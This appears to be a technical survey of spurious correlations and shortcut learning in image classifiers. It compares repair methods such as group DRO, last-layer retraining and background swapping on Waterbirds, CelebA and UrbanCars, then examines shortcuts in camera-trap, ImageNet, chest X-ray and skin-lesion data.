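With standard settings, both methods reached a training accuracy of almost 100% in every group. Even the largest group loss was then close to zero, so group DRO had nothing left to correct. The remaining errors were on new photographs, which neither objective includes.

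In this situation, group DRO was 17 points better than ERM on Waterbirds, far more than the sampling error of about two points. Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that group DRO brings no improvement here is true of CelebA but not of Waterbirds. The extra weight on minority groups early in training may have had a lasting effect on the network.

Under the strong penalty, neither method could fit every training photograph. ERM can leave its errors in the smallest group because misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land lowers training accuracy by only 1.2 points. On Waterbirds, it classified 97.6% of the training set correctly but only 35.7% of the worst group. Concentrating errors in one group does not help group DRO, which reached 97.5% on its worst training group. Early stopping has a similar effect. After one pass through the training data, the ERM network had learned the background but little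 about the exceptions, whereas group DRO had given the exceptions more weight from the start.

Simple overfitting cannot explain the shortcut, because the standard remedies for overfitting made ERM worse. This fits the margin argument that a tight limit on the weights favours the feature that needs the smallest weights.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy for waterbirds on land was 15.4 points lower on test photographs than on training photographs, compared with 1.0 point for landbirds on land. The team therefore added a correction of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training photographs in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training has to reduce the smaller group's loss further before the two corrected losses are equal. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and by 1.1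 points on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Most of the benefit comes from balancing the groups and not from the maximum in the objective. In a wider search over settings, Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a network that saw photographs from all groups equally often:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% |
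| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Equal sampling accounts for nearly nine tenths of the gain on both datasets. All three methods used the same photographs, pretrained weights, coarse labels and cross-entropy loss, so none of these makes the failure inevitable. Much of the failure occurs only when the loss is averaged over groups of very unequal size. However, group DRO adjusts every weight in the network, so its success does not show whether it repairs the features or the way the last layer uses them.

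### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities by changing the last layer alone. Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM on the full training set, using no group labels.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the last layer.
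3. Take held-out photographs with known groups and keep the same number from each group. The validation set of Waterbirds has 133 photographs in each of its smaller groups, which gives a balanced set of 532.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the features of these photographs. Repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, which is more than the number of photographs available for fitting. The team therefore penalised the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. The strength of this penalty is the only setting to tune.

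Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. These results are close to those of group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets. The feature extractor had learned only from the skewed data, so its output already contained everything the new layer used to recognise birds.

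A second experiment supports this without refitting. The team trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
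| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the background removed, all four networks recognised the birds almost equally well. Even the network trained without any exceptions reached 94.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for a whole picture were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A real network on Waterbirds thus behaves much like the earlier example with one weight for the body and one for the background. It recognises the bird but gives the background enough weight to change the predicted class.

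The network in the last row of the table was trained only on birds against grey, so it could not have learned the correlation from Waterbirds. Yet it scored 75.2% on pictures with backgrounds, hardly better than the network trained on the 95% data. Unfamiliar backgrounds may interfere with its recognition of the birds, or the pretrained weights may already link some scenes with some birds. Worst-group accuracy can therefore be low even without a spurious correlation in the training set.

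### Whether robust training improves the features

If group DRO works by teaching the network better features than ERM does, it should still outperform ERM after both networks' last layers are refitted. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), by largely the same team, tested this on Waterbirds. Refitting raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the robust training methods beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting.

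Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers already weighted the features about as well as possible. When group DRO training ran too long and worst-group accuracy collapsed, refitting restored most of it, because the features had survived and only their weighting had deteriorated.

Weight decay gave a similar result on CelebA. Ordinary networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy of any setting tried, about five points below the best. After refitting the last layer, the network trained without weight decay had the highest. The strong weight decay that group DRO needs therefore probably matters more for the last layer than for the features.

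Results on Waterbirds exaggerate how much ERM learns about birds from skewed data. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with no Waterbirds training except a last layer fitted to the balanced validation photographs, reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Training the extractor on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. A larger network, a ConvNeXt pretrained on the bigger ImageNet-22k collection, reached 94.0% without that extra training and 94.3% with it. ImageNet-22k has labels for many of the same bird species, so the network had learned from fine labels before any training on coarse ones. The team that ran these experiments advises against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning.

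Networks trained from random weights provide better evidence that a network can learn core features alongside a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet on images with two halves. The shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The label depended on the bottom half, which showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refitted last layer classified the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained without the shortcut.

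CelebA also provides better evidence than Waterbirds because training on it improved every tested network's features. For many of those networks, gender became harder to predict from the features during training. ERM can therefore weaken the representation of a spurious attribute while the last layer still relies on it.

### Where refitting falls short

Refitting did not always work on the images with two halves. When the halves always agreed in training, before refitting every network scored 0% on images where they conflicted. Refitting still gave high accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but not for the cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. When the correlation was perfect and the core feature was complicated, training did not produce good enough features for refitting to work.

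Pretraining matters for similar reasons. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive even after refitting. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training photographs, the disadvantage of skipping pretraining was much smaller.

For some biases, the features are a larger part of the problem than the last layer. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by their surface texture. When a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 classifies it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Training the whole network on ImageNet pictures with textures scrambled by an artistic filter raised this to 81.4%. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted only the last layer on the same pictures, it rose to 34.0%, so the last layer can account for about a fifth of the increase.

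The photographs used for refitting also matter. Jo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on Waterbirds but only 80.7% on CelebA for refitting on balanced training photographs instead of held-out ones. A likely reason is that the extractor has memorised some of the training exceptions, which would make their features easier to classify than those of new exceptions. Refitting on them would then give a misleading measure of which features are reliable.

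Last-layer retraining fails when the retraining data contain no exceptions to the correlation. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the minority groups from Waterbirds, it scored 15.1%, compared with 33.4% for ERM. Yet the network trained on a perfect correlation recognised 94.0% of birds in the worst group when they were shown against grey. A network can therefore contain the useful features even when nothing in the data shows that they should have more weight than the background.

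### Finding exceptions through errors

Most training sets have no group labels. Just Train Twice, a method that Evan Liu and colleagues published in 2021, uses one network's mistakes to guess which photographs are exceptions. The first network trains with ERM for a limited time. A second network then trains on the full set, with much more weight on the photographs the first one misclassified.

Suppose the first network misclassifies 90% of the 240 minority photographs in Waterbirds and 3% of the 4,555 majority ones. It makes 216 errors on minority photographs and 137 on majority ones. Counting each error 100 times when training the second network raises the minority photographs' share of the total weight from 5% to about 54%, even though many of the errors are majority photographs. If the first network instead trained until it classified every photograph correctly, there would be no errors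 to count, and the second network would train on the original data. The method therefore depends on stopping the first network's training while it still relies on the shortcut.

Kirichenko and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA for Just Train Twice. The method removes much of the failure without group labels on the training photographs, which is further evidence that ERM's early errors follow the spurious attribute.

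The link between training time and errors is less regular than methods such as Just Train Twice require. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA can fall during training when it is expected to rise. LaBonte and colleagues traced this decline to class upsampling and concluded that such methods may be justified only with suitable class balancing.

Label noise is a more serious problem, because a mislabelled photograph also has a high loss. Jo and colleagues flipped a random share of the training labels in Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy. Automatic feature reweighting, one of the methods they compared, refits the last layer with extra weight on photographs that a first network gets wrong.

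| Labels flipped | Group DRO | Automatic feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 88.3% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 58.7% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 52.9% |

Mislabeled examples can easily outnumber the real members of a rare group. Flipping a tenth of the labels mislabels about 350 landbirds on land as waterbirds, while only 50 real waterbirds on land keep their label. A minority group formed from these labels would consist mostly of mislabeled landbirds.

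### Balancing without a special method

Idrissi and colleagues found in 2022 that simple balancing, when carefully tuned, could compete with such methods. Their group-balanced baseline subsamples the groups and then trains with ERM. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA.

The Waterbirds result comes from just 224 training photographs. The pretrained features already gave 88.2% with only a new last layer, so the network did not need to learn to recognise birds from so few images. A small balanced set seems to be enough to determine which existing features the network uses.

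Balancing only the classes needs no group labels for training, and Idrissi and colleagues obtained good results with it too. LaBonte and colleagues point out that these results depended on extensive tuning with group labels. Stopping training at the right time largely avoids the decline that upsampling causes on CelebA, but an engineer without group labels would not know when to stop.

### Choosing among trained models

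Kirichenko and colleagues note that almost every method in this field uses group labels somewhere, even if only in a validation set for choosing settings. They argue that an engineer who has such labels should also train on them.

Choosing a model by its average accuracy can undo a repair. In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM had an average accuracy of 97.0% on data with the same make-up as the Waterbirds training set, and group DRO had 93.5%. An engineer who picked the model with the higher average would reject group DRO, even though its worst-group accuracy was 28 points higher. Selection also matters a great deal for ordinary training. In the margin-control experiments, ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 15 points higher when the team used group labels to choose its settings.

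Roder and Schweighofer used overall validation accuracy, not group labels, to choose when to stop each method. Group DRO then reached 82.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% in the original study, and last-layer retraining reached 90.7% instead of 92.9%. Differences between the two teams' training runs may explain part of these drops. Last-layer retraining may have dropped less because it has only one setting to tune. Even these results benefited from the balanced validation set.

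A method that trains without group labels can still depend on them to choose the stopping time and other settings. Its published accuracy then shows how good a model the method can produce, which is useful evidence about the cause of the bias, but it is a poor estimate of the accuracy an engineer would get without knowing the groups.

### Replacing the background

Background replacement removes the correlation from the training images and then trains the classifier in the ordinary way. In AutoBackSwap, Roder and Schweighofer's version, a person marks which patches contain the bird in 287 photographs, about 6% of the Waterbirds training set. A small network learns from these marks to find the bird in the other photographs. An image generator fills the hole left by each bird, and the program pastes the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds during training.

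The program doesn't need group labels because it can choose the class of the new background at random. Backgrounds from waterbird photographs usually show water and those from landbird photographs usually show land, so choosing at random breaks the correlation between bird class and background. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the full training set and with the 240 minority photographs removed.

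| Method | With minority groups | Without minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues (2021) | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | 92.2% |

Only the last two methods still work when every training bird stands on its usual background. Both use information about where the bird is, and the 2021 method requires an exact mask for every photograph. When the correlation is perfect, the labels alone don't determine whether the task is to classify the bird or the scene, and the masks supply that information. The loss, the coarse labels and the network are the same as for ERM, so breaking the correlation is enough to prevent most of the failure.

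The quality of the new background had little effect. Filling the hole with scrambled pixels or the picture's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Marking too small an area as bird lowered accuracy far more than marking too large a one, perhaps because parts of the bird stayed in the background.

General-purpose augmentation, which alters training images regardless of their content, can have the opposite effect. Mixing images together and changing their colours lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9% on the data without minority groups. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* reports that erasing random rectangles may also encourage the network to use the background, because a rectangle can cover a small bird completely but rarely covers the whole background.

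On Spawrious, AutoBackSwap usually improved on ERM but did not remove the failure. It raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3% in the hardest many-to-many task, but scored 88.9% against ERM's 89.1% in the easiest task. The method also depends on the shortcut being in the background, so it would not help on CelebA.

### Two shortcuts at once

A repair aimed at one shortcut may leave others in place. UrbanCars, a 2023 dataset, tests this with pictures assembled from a car, an urban or rural background, and a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. These two coarse classes combine 196 car models. Both the background and the second object correlate with the label in the 8,000 training pictures.

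The table gives accuracy on data with the usual combinations, then how many percentage points it drops when one or both cues indicate the wrong class.

| Training | Usual accuracy | Drop, background wrong | Drop, object wrong | Drop, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for 1 pass | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 37.6 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for 2 passes | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
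| Just Train Twice, first network trained for 40 passes | 97.7% | 15.8 | 10.7 | 69.3 |

A classifier trained with ERM usually classifies the car correctly when either cue alone is misleading, with accuracy above 80%, but accuracy falls to 28.4% when both are. A test that varied only the background would miss most of this failure.

Just Train Twice weakened one shortcut and strengthened the other, and training the first network for one more pass reversed which shortcut was weakened. The researchers compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole. It probably happens because the first network's errors identify exceptions to whichever cue it relies on most at that moment. Giving those pictures more weight makes that cue less useful, while the other remains predictive. Accuracy with both cues wrong still improved in each case, so the total effect was positive. When the first network trained for 40 passes,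 the result was almost the same as for ERM, probably because that network made too few errors to guide the second.

The same study used masks to create extra pictures with either the background or the object swapped. It then trained a separate last layer for each kind of change and another for the original pictures, plus a small classifier to combine them. The drop with both cues wrong shrank from 69.2 to 5.9 points when the feature extractor trained along with these layers, but only to 43.3 points when the extractor was frozen. On this dataset, new last layers alone achieved about two fifths of the improvement, so the bias does not lie entirely in how the last layer weights good features.

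Suppressing both shortcuts worked because the researchers knew about both and had a way to alter each. An engineer working with natural photographs may not know how many shortcuts they contain.

### Results from 2026

Three methods from 2026 report worst-group accuracies of about 91% to 93% on Waterbirds. They use different information to get there.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Additional information |
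|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | | Bird location in 287 photographs |
| HSFM | 93.1% | 89.2% | Hard validation photographs in training, group labels for choosing the model |
| POTER | 90.9% | 90.4% | Validation photographs with group labels, used to weight the training set |

*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) keeps the feature extractor frozen, as in last-layer retraining, but trains the new layer on adjusted features rather than directly on balanced photographs. The method starts from the features of a few training photographs, only 16 per class on Waterbirds, and adjusts them so that a last layer trained on them should have a low loss on the validation photographs that are hardest for the classifier. When the team used an image generator to visualise such edits, waterbirds on water turned into waterbirds on land, so the method had in effect produced the missing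 exceptions inside the feature space.

POTER, by Jo and colleagues, weights each training photograph by how closely its features match those of minority validation photographs in the same class. The network then trains once with these weights. Because the weights do not depend on the loss, they are less sensitive to wrong labels. With 30% of the Waterbirds training labels flipped but the validation labels still correct, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 52.2% for group DRO.

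POTER's weights also show that the training data need not be perfectly balanced. Waterbirds on water still account for about 78% of their class's weight, down from 95%, based on the average weight of each group. The background therefore still helps predict the label, yet the classifier reaches 90.9%.

The CelebA figures for HSFM and POTER come from different training sets. Yazdan Parast and colleagues used a version with equal numbers of blond and dark-haired people, in which blond men make up 2.9% of the portraits instead of 0.85%. They took their comparison figures from other papers, and those for group DRO and last-layer retraining match the original results on the full training set. The difference between 89.2% and 90.4% could also be due to chance, since it corresponds to about two portraits out of the 180 of blond men in the test set.

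Last-layer retraining on a large pretrained ConvNeXt scored higher on Waterbirds than any of these methods, reaching 97.2% in 2022, along with 92.2% on CelebA. These scores reflect the features available before training more than the repair. Label errors make small differences between the top scores hard to interpret. If the estimate that 7% of the waterbirds on land are mislabelled landbirds is right, a network can reach 97% only by matching the faulty labels and calling some of those landbirds "waterbird".

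## Failures on natural photographs and medical images

Researchers deliberately built the correlations into Waterbirds and UrbanCars, so they knew which attribute to test. The correlations in wildlife camera pictures and archived hospital X-rays are unplanned, and often nobody recorded the attributes. To demonstrate a shortcut in such images, a researcher has to show that accuracy falls when an attribute stops matching the label, and that the attribute causes the fall.

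### Camera traps at new locations

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial labelling service. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For two photographs of cows at the seaside, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow", although one list included "mammal". These photographs are only an illustration, because a service that lists five labels may use most of them to describe the scene.

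To measure this, the team used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Their dataset has 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 labels. Some labels are single species, such as "coyote", and others are coarse, such as "bird". The spurious attribute is the location. All pictures from one camera trap share a background, and each location has its own mix of animals, so a classifier that recognises the location can make a better guess at the animal.

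Beery and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on 13,553 pictures taken at ten locations on even days of the month. They tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on odd days, and on pictures from nine other locations. The table gives the share of animals the network misclassified. The cameras take bursts of up to five pictures, and two rows use the network's most confident answer in a burst as its answer for the whole burst.

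| Input | Known locations | New locations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 |
| Whole picture, best answer per burst | 17.7% | 34.5% | 16.8 |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 |
| Cropped, best answer per burst | 7.1% | 15.8% | 8.7 |

Cropping removes most of the background and halves the difference in error rate between new and known locations, which is expected if the background causes errors. But cropping also enlarges small animals and removes the need to find them, which helps at every location. Even with cropping, the error rate at new locations is more than twice the rate at known ones.

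The lighting (infrared on some cameras, white flash on others) and the animals' distance and angle change along with the background. The same coyote may also pass the same camera on consecutive days, which would make the known locations easier even if the classifier used no shortcut. The new locations had a similar overall mix of animals, so harder animals probably don't explain the difference. The team also tried a training method meant to remove location information from the features, but it did not help. Either the method failed to remove that information or location was not the main problem.

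Koh and colleagues treat a new camera location as a new domain, and accuracy can fall in a new domain for many reasons. The experiment shows that the classifier fails at new locations, but only the partial improvement from cropping links the failure to the background.

### Swapping the background of ImageNet photographs

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background in ImageNet photographs by changing it and leaving the object alone. They merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine coarse ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They then cut the object out of each test photograph and pasted it onto the background of another. The new background came from the same coarse class in one version of the test set, Mixed-Same, and from a random class in another, Mixed-Rand.

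Both versions have cut edges and faint traces of the old background, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects the class of the new background and not the damage from pasting. The team calls this difference the background gap. The table gives results for two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels and one on the nine coarse labels.

| Test pictures | 1,000 labels | Nine labels |
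|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap (points) | 6.0 | 14.3 |

Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes.

Both networks lose about 20 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, but the mismatched backgrounds may not cause the whole fall. The ImageNet network already loses 13.9 of those points when the background comes from the right class. Some of that loss may be due to mismatch rather than pasting, because "bird" covers both penguins and parrots. A parrot on an ice sheet therefore counts as having a background of its own class. The mismatch could account for anywhere between 6 and 20 points of this network's fall.

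The two networks also do equally well on random backgrounds. The one trained on coarse labels has a larger gap because it does better when the background fits, so a small gap does not always mean that a network does better on misleading backgrounds.

An average gap can hide changes in both directions, since a new background may correct some answers and make others wrong. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) therefore pairs the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand pictures of each object and keeps a pair only if the object's pixels, position and size are identical. A researcher can then count how many answers change because of the background.

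Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on backgrounds alone, with the object's bounding box blacked out or covered by background. These networks were right 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds contain information about the label, but not that ordinary networks use it. The scores also slightly overstate how much information the backgrounds contain, because the box reveals the size of the missing object. A network trained only on objects against black, without any backgrounds, still scored about 23% on such pictures.

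When the team searched for the most harmful backgrounds, the effect was far larger than the average gap. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network assign the background's class. One insect background led a ResNet-50 to classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects. These are worst cases from a search through many backgrounds, so they do not estimate how often a network fails on ordinary photographs.

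Training on Mixed-Rand pictures breaks the correlation between background and label while keeping the objects and labels. A network trained this way scored 17.3 points higher on Mixed-Rand than one trained on the original photographs, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the test sets that contained the correct object. It was less accurate on the original photographs, where the background helps.

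### The same photographs with coarse and fine labels

An appendix to *Noise or Signal* tests coarse labels directly, which the earlier experiments on label granularity did not do. Xiao and colleagues chose 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine groups, 144 in total. They trained networks on the same photographs each time, first with 144 separate labels and then with the labels merged two, four, eight and sixteen at a time, down to nine labels.

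The network with 144 labels had a background gap of 13.3 points, 2.3 points smaller than the gap with nine labels. Finer labels reduced reliance on the background by only about a seventh, and they lowered accuracy on the original photographs.

The entropy calculation for Waterbirds suggested a much larger benefit from species labels, but it did not account for the link between natural backgrounds and subclasses such as penguins and parrots. Each fine label also had fewer photographs, which may have made the core features harder to learn.

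The team also found that using sixteen times as much training data improved accuracy on every test set but left the gap almost unchanged. Neither the labels nor the amount of data explains why networks trained on all of ImageNet have much smaller gaps, and Xiao and colleagues leave this question open.

### What newer classifiers score

More accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they also tended to have smaller background gaps. This suggests that general progress might eventually remove the problem, but later results on the same test are mixed. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) finds larger gaps for DINOv2 transformers, which were pretrained without labels on a very large image collection, than for standard networks trained on ImageNet alone.

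The best model in that comparison had a gap of only 2.4 points. It first selects the object's region, then classifies it with the rest of the picture masked out. On a bird test based on Waterbirds, this two-stage model reached 86.2% accuracy, while models that masked their features only after processing the whole picture levelled off at about 76%, even with a perfect mask. Masking that late is less effective because the features at the bird's position already contain information from the background.

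*LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports results on the test for three networks pretrained on images with text. With a linear classifier on their frozen features, accuracy was 17 to 19 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original photographs. Subtracting the loss that already occurs on Mixed-Same leaves background gaps of 11 to 12 points, only slightly smaller than the 14.3 points for the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes in 2020.

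A newer test replaces the choice between matching and random backgrounds with a scale. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut 12,321 objects out of ImageNet photographs and prepared 1,137 scenes with the original object removed. To decide how badly an object fits a scene, they used the last layers of ten trained classifiers. If $u_i$ is the list of last-layer weights for class $i$, the distance between two classes is

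$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_j \rVert} ,$$

averaged over the ten networks after putting them on a common scale. For each scene, the team ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by their distance from the object that was originally there, and inserted objects from all parts of the ranking.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models tested, by about 9 to 19 points from the nearest classes to the farthest. The decline persisted when the team controlled statistically for the object's position and size, the particular object and scene, and visible edges. The models were trained on up to 1,000 fine labels or on captions, so neither kind of training prevented the problem.

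Measuring the distance between classes in the classifier's own last layer is partly circular. If a classifier uses backgrounds, that layer will place two classes close together partly because they appear in similar places. Bersch and colleagues repeated the analysis with distances from separately pretrained networks and found the same decline. Distances from a dictionary hierarchy or from the text of class names gave different curves. Accuracy therefore seems to depend more on visual similarity than on similarity in meaning.

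In some scenes, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related to the scene. These were more often streets, rooms and other human surroundings than natural landscapes. The team has no firm explanation, but a scene may bias the classifier towards the scene's own class, which would reduce accuracy most when the inserted object already resembles that class.

### Objects that the network detects but does not name

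The last-layer experiments on Waterbirds suggested that a network can recognise the bird and still misclassify it. Bersch and colleagues looked for similar cases inside ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides each picture into square patches and collects information from them in a summary vector. They decoded a class from each patch in 75,000 of their composite pictures.

In one kind of error, many patches indicated the right object but the final answer was wrong. The correct class was among the top five predictions from the summary vector in 98.7% of these cases. Both the patches and the summary vector moved towards the object up to the second-last layer. In the last layer, the patches kept moving towards it, but a measure of the summary vector's closeness to the correct class fell from about 48% to 23%.

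A simple rule corrected some of these errors by switching to the second-highest-scoring class when its score was close to the top class's and its patches formed a more compact cluster. The rule corrected 4,277 of the errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points, although the team chose the rule's thresholds using the same pictures.

Such errors became only moderately more common as objects and scenes grew less related. Most of the fall in accuracy came from pictures in which few patches indicated the object. Refitting the last layer would probably help less with these pictures than it does on Waterbirds, because an unsuitable scene seems to interfere with recognising the object.

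### Spurious features found class by class

A background test checks only the attribute that the experimenter thought of. For Singla and Feizi's Salient ImageNet, people looked at the image regions that activate a network's features for a class and judged whether each region belonged to the object. This method can uncover unexpected attributes, but it takes a lot of human work.

Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues (2024), in *WASP*, automate the search with CLIP, which represents pictures and words as lists of numbers in the same space. They start the last-layer weights $w_k$ of each ImageNet class at the position of the class name and train them on the photographs. During training the weights drift, and the team looks for unrelated words that they have approached. If $m(c)$ is the position of a word or phrase $c$, its score for class $k$ is

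$$w_k \cdot m(c) - \min_{j}\, w_j \cdot m(c) .$$

For the class "fire truck", one high-scoring word was "firemen". ImageNet has no class for firemen, so a network can use them as evidence for a fire truck without losing accuracy on another class.

To test whether this matters, the team generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and did the same for a Bernese mountain dog with and without shrimp and pasta. They checked the pictures by hand. The table gives the share of pictures that each network classified as the animal shown.

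| Network | Peafowl | Peafowl with firemen | Dog | Dog with shrimp and pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100.0% | 4.6% | 96.2% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 30.1% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 100.0% | 55.9% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| Swin-B | 100.0% | 81.5% | 95.2% | 72.6% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 100.0% | 5.3% | 99.8% | 10.6% |

The fine-tuned CLIP network classified 93.4% of the pictures of peafowl with firemen as fire trucks, although none contained a fire truck. This specific error is stronger evidence of a spurious correlation than the fall in accuracy, which could also occur because the bird is smaller when it shares the picture.

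The result for the dog is less clear. The CLIP network classified 37.2% of the pictures with shrimp as "American lobster", and about half of its predictions were neither the dog nor the lobster. ImageNet has classes for plates and for carbonara, so some of these predictions may describe something in the picture.

The researchers found the combinations by examining a CLIP network, so that network's poor scores are partly due to how the combinations were chosen. They tested only a few selected combinations, so the results show that strong class-specific shortcuts exist but not how common they are among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

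### Hospitals in chest X-rays

Researchers cannot easily edit an X-ray to look as if it came from another hospital, because the hospital affects the image in many small ways. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) gives the example of tokens that a hospital places in the field of view. These cover only a few pixels, but they become a shortcut if most training scans of one disease come from that hospital.

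Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that pneumonia classifiers could recognise the hospital a scan came from, and that they often did worse on scans from outside hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 about COVID-19 detectors, whose shortcuts included digital marks on the scans. When the positive and negative scans in a training set come from different collections, anything that identifies the collection also predicts the diagnosis.

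A hypothetical example shows how much this can inflate a test result. Hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 scans, with 300 pneumonia cases from A and 10 from B. Suppose that a classifier using only the lungs can reach an AUC (the ranking measure from the chest-drain study) of 0.75 in either hospital. The table compares three classifiers, assuming that the evidence from the lungs is normally distributed with the same spread in sick and healthy patients.

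| What the classifier uses | AUC, hospitals pooled | AUC within A | AUC within B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lungs only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both, in the best combination | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the pooled test, a classifier that uses no information from the lungs scores higher than one that uses only the lungs. Stratifying by hospital, or calculating the AUC separately for each one, removes this advantage because all the scans in a stratum come from the same hospital. The comparison of pneumothorax cases with and without a chest drain was also stratified, although it divided only the positive scans.

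Within either hospital, the combined classifier ranks patients just as well as the one that uses only the lungs. But at a third hospital with equipment like A's and as few pneumonia cases as B, the combined classifier would raise far too many false alarms.

### Camera quality and rulers in skin images

Skin-cancer datasets mix sources in a similar way. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* described training images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic that used different cameras. Doctors at the cancer clinic often place a ruler next to a lesion to track its growth, so a classifier can learn to associate the ruler and that clinic's camera with cancer. Neither cue will help it classify a mole that a patient photographs with a phone. The newspaper also mentions a classifier that produced 40% more false positives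 on images with clinicians' ink marks.

The newspaper was reporting on G-AUDIT, a method that Drenkow and colleagues developed for finding such risks before anyone trains a diagnostic classifier. It gives each recorded attribute two scores:

- Utility is the information that the attribute carries about the label, as in the entropy calculation for Waterbirds, adjusted for the number of categories.
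- Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. If the disease itself changes the image, the method trains separate networks for healthy and diseased cases, so that they cannot infer the attribute from the diagnosis.

An attribute must meet both conditions to become a shortcut. The team applied the method to the ISIC 2019 training set of 25,331 skin lesion images, with the labels reduced to malignant and benign.

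| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age of the patient | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size have nothing to do with cancer, but they can reveal the camera or the clinic. A network could predict an image's original height even after all the images had been resized to the same dimensions, so the camera evidently leaves other traces.

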